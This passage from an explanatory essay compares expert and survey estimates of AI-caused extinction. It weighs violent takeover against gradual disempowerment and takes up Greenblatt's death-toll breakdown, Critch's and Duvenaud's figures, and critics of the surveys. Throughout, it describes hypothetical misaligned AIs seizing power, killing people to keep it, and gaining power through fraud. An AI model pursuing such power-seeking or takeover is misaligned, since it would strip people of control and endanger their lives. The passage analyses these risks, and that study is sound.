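| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction from AI | At least 10% |
| Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | AI killing everyone within ten years | Over 10% |
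| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Irving, reported in October 2026 | Extinction, with no time limit | About 50% |

The Metaculus figure excludes futures in which people survive without power, while Duvenaud's includes worlds in which people are "not literally dead". A single person's estimates can also differ widely depending on which outcomes they count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46 per cent for Paul Christiano among estimates of extinction risk, but in 2023 he gave that figure for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of most people dying in that time at 20 per cent. More recently, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's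 human extinction warning*.

The summit attendees did not agree on what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence. The phrase "outside human control" is just as vague. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only "a sizable minority" feared losing control of it with very harmful results. Some respondents may have been thinking of AI that people allow to work unsupervised. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* points out that the survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of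 2026.

The estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as the 2023 survey to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. Most of the summit attendees had also chosen to work on these risks, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views.

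Broader groups of researchers are more optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in a University College London survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54 per cent said AI has more benefits than risks and 9 per cent said the reverse. The survey took place in summer 2024, before models that reason at length became available. Respondents could also have said that AI has more benefits than risks while believing it has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

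Some recent surveys ask about much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with practical precautions, they gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10 per cent chance of causing one.

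But a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or hard-to-measure damage to civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage without threatening humanity's future. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts' figures therefore can't be read as estimates for either path.

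### How the risk divides between the paths

Most surveys ask for a single total. An exception is a 2021 survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett, who asked leading AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say what kind it was likely to have been. The average answers were:

- **Sudden superintelligence:** 16 per cent.
- **Christiano's violent scenario:** 16 per cent. AIs that have come to seek influence eventually push people aside.
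- **Christiano's quiet scenario:** 18 per cent. This is the story about measurable goals.
- **War and misuse:** 26 per cent.
- **Other:** 25 per cent.

These shares assume that an existential catastrophe from AI has already happened. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 10 per cent, the chance of Christiano's quiet scenario would be 1.8 per cent. The categories also don't match the two paths exactly. A sudden superintelligence might take over without force, and some of the "other" scenarios were variations on the first three. Excluding war and misuse, the quiet path could account for 18 to 59 per cent of all catastrophes, depending on how those scenarios would unfold.

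In October 2024, Critch put more weight on gradual change. He gave a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGIs and go extinct as a result, and a further 50 per cent chance that they would die out after gradually ceding control to AI. That left a 15 per cent chance of survival. If humanity avoided the early disaster, its chance of dying out gradually would be 50 out of 65, or about 77 per cent.

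Critch expected most of the early risk to come before 2030, with everyone dead by 2040. The gradual process would take about a decade longer. The two paths differ in probability and timing in these estimates, but everyone dies on both. Some of the gradual cases might also turn violent, because armed conflict is one of the ways Critch says people could die, along with pollution and resource depletion.

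Wiblin asked Duvenaud how much of his 70 to 80 per cent estimate came from gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only the total. He had already said that in the most likely future, people go some way towards gradual disempowerment before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

Duvenaud's total estimate of doom also depends heavily on what he values. He expects competition to replace people with beings that care about growth and little else. If he thought a future full of such competing beings was good, his estimate would fall to 5 or 10 per cent, mostly from the chance that a single stable power would fix the wrong values in place. Two people could therefore agree with all his forecasts and still give estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

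Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10 per cent. The models also had to choose the most likely main cause, and they chose rogue AI in 88 per cent of answers and competitive pressure in another 10 per cent. Competitive pressure, which includes companies automating work until people depend on AI, is the closest option to the quiet path, although it also includes automated warfare.

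The models' answers probably reflect what people have written more than the risk itself. In 18 per cent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Violent takeover may simply be the more common story. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with people in the field, takeover by unaligned AI was also the most common account of how AI could cause an existential disaster. Some interviewees instead emphasised gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions.

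### How many people would die in a takeover

Even a violent takeover might not kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2025 that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and there would be a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Greenblatt described the estimate as very speculative. It counts deaths from three causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
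|---|---|---|
| AIs expand their industry until Earth can no longer support people | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs kill people to gain or keep power | 5% | About a quarter of people on average, if industry has not caused extinction |
| AIs want people dead | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to about half.

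The largest part of the estimate depends on how much an AI would have to give up to keep people alive. An all-powerful AI with no reason to protect people would probably kill them as a side effect of its industry. But Greenblatt thinks moving them into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. So even a slight preference for keeping people alive might save them.

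Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. They might care a little about humans, or expect some other civilisation to reward them for sparing humans. There is about a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, so people would be safe from industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 per cent of cases. Allowing also for the possibility that AIs care a lot about people or do not want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people at about 25 per cent.

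On average, industrial expansion would kill about 30 per cent of people. Well over half of the expected deaths would therefore come after AIs had taken power. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to take over securely without killing people. A limited lead could make a war deadlier as well as longer.

A takeover need not kill many people. Greenblatt points out that successful coups often involve little killing, partly because killing people can provoke more resistance. One commenter objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, while AIs would not. Greenblatt replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries need few of their citizens, and that indiscriminate killing does little to help a coup succeed, though he accepted that it might help an AI.

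Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubts that anyone would survive because an AI cared slightly about humans. He argues that any weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping today's people alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. For example, an AI that liked humanlike conversation might build something that was better at it. Soares also thinks the idea that aliens would pay for human survival is too specific to deserve a high probability. In most versions, the AI would store copies of people's minds, which most people would call death.

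Another critic compared the AI to someone who would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple. That person would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of the grocery budget on apples. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise give them nothing if it could use the same resources for something it preferred. Greenblatt meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became. Humans sometimes care about others in this way, but it is uncertain whether AIs would.

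The two sides disagree much less about humanity's long-term future. Soares and Greenblatt both think that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin it, and that any surviving humans would live at best like animals in a zoo. Depending on who is right, the expected death toll could differ by billions, but the expected loss of humanity's potential would hardly change. Greenblatt therefore doubts that the dispute should much affect what people do about the risk.

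The overall danger is the death toll from a takeover multiplied by the chance of one. Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt, in 2026 put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent, and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining the two estimates gives a 9 per cent chance of extinction and about 1.4 billion expected deaths.

None of this covers the lawful, non-violent path, because Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases in which AIs gain power by paying or trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals. The definition does cover fraud and broken promises, so it includes some non-violent takeovers.

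Without a seizure of power, one of the three causes of death would mostly disappear. Industrial expansion could still kill people, but AIs that had kept their agreements for decades might be more likely to leave people enough to live on. Matthew Barnett expects enough wealth to support everyone, while Critch expects extinction. The example at the start of this section uses a death toll of one-tenth, which falls between those views, but there is no evidence that this figure is more accurate than 1 per cent or 60 per cent.

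### The case for doubting both paths

Some experts think all these estimates are far too high. Yann LeCun considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. This finding is good evidence against an immediate takeover, but weaker evidence about systems ten years from now.

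Other critics object to the surveys themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took existential risk for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Respondents could put the risk at zero, and some did. But only 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. If people who worry about AI were more likely to accept, the results would overstate how worried researchers are.

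Lack of knowledge could bias the answers the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already worry are more likely to study the arguments, so the gap in worry between informed and uninformed experts doesn't show which group is right.

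Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that dangerous AI would be conscious or aware of its own mortality. The arguments about bargaining and power-seeking don't need that assumption. The review left out blog posts and preprints, where much of the debate takes place, and its search was done in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

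Bareis and colleagues also make a broader argument that is harder to answer: these scenarios can't be proved or disproved, and researchers should pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is becoming part of society. The critics they cite worry about the power of large technology companies and society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure. Both would also be early steps on the quiet path, so someone who thinks extinction is science fiction could support many of the same safeguards as someone who fears gradual disempowerment.

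Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no conclusive argument for why people couldn't live forever on a small share of the machine economy's income, and called this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story of non-violent loss of control. That story also requires AI to replace most human work, governments to fail to respond, the loss of control to be permanent, and the AIs to use their power badly. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. Violent scenarios also depend on a series of steps. But there are several ways to reach each outcome, so showing that one story is unlikely doesn't rule out the others.

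Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the risk at between 10 and 20 per cent, but told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. Epoch AI found that a group of forecasters had mostly been right about how AI would score on AI research benchmarks in 2025. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their good record makes that estimate only a little more reliable, because predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting an event that has never happened.

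The estimates don't show clearly which path would kill more people. If rogue AI represents the violent path and competitive pressure the non-violent one, the language models' answers make the violent path about nine times as likely. If the violent path would kill half of humanity and the non-violent path a tenth, the violent path would cause 44 times as many expected deaths. With Critch's figures, everyone dies on either path, and the gradual one causes about 1.4 times as many expected deaths as the early loss of control.
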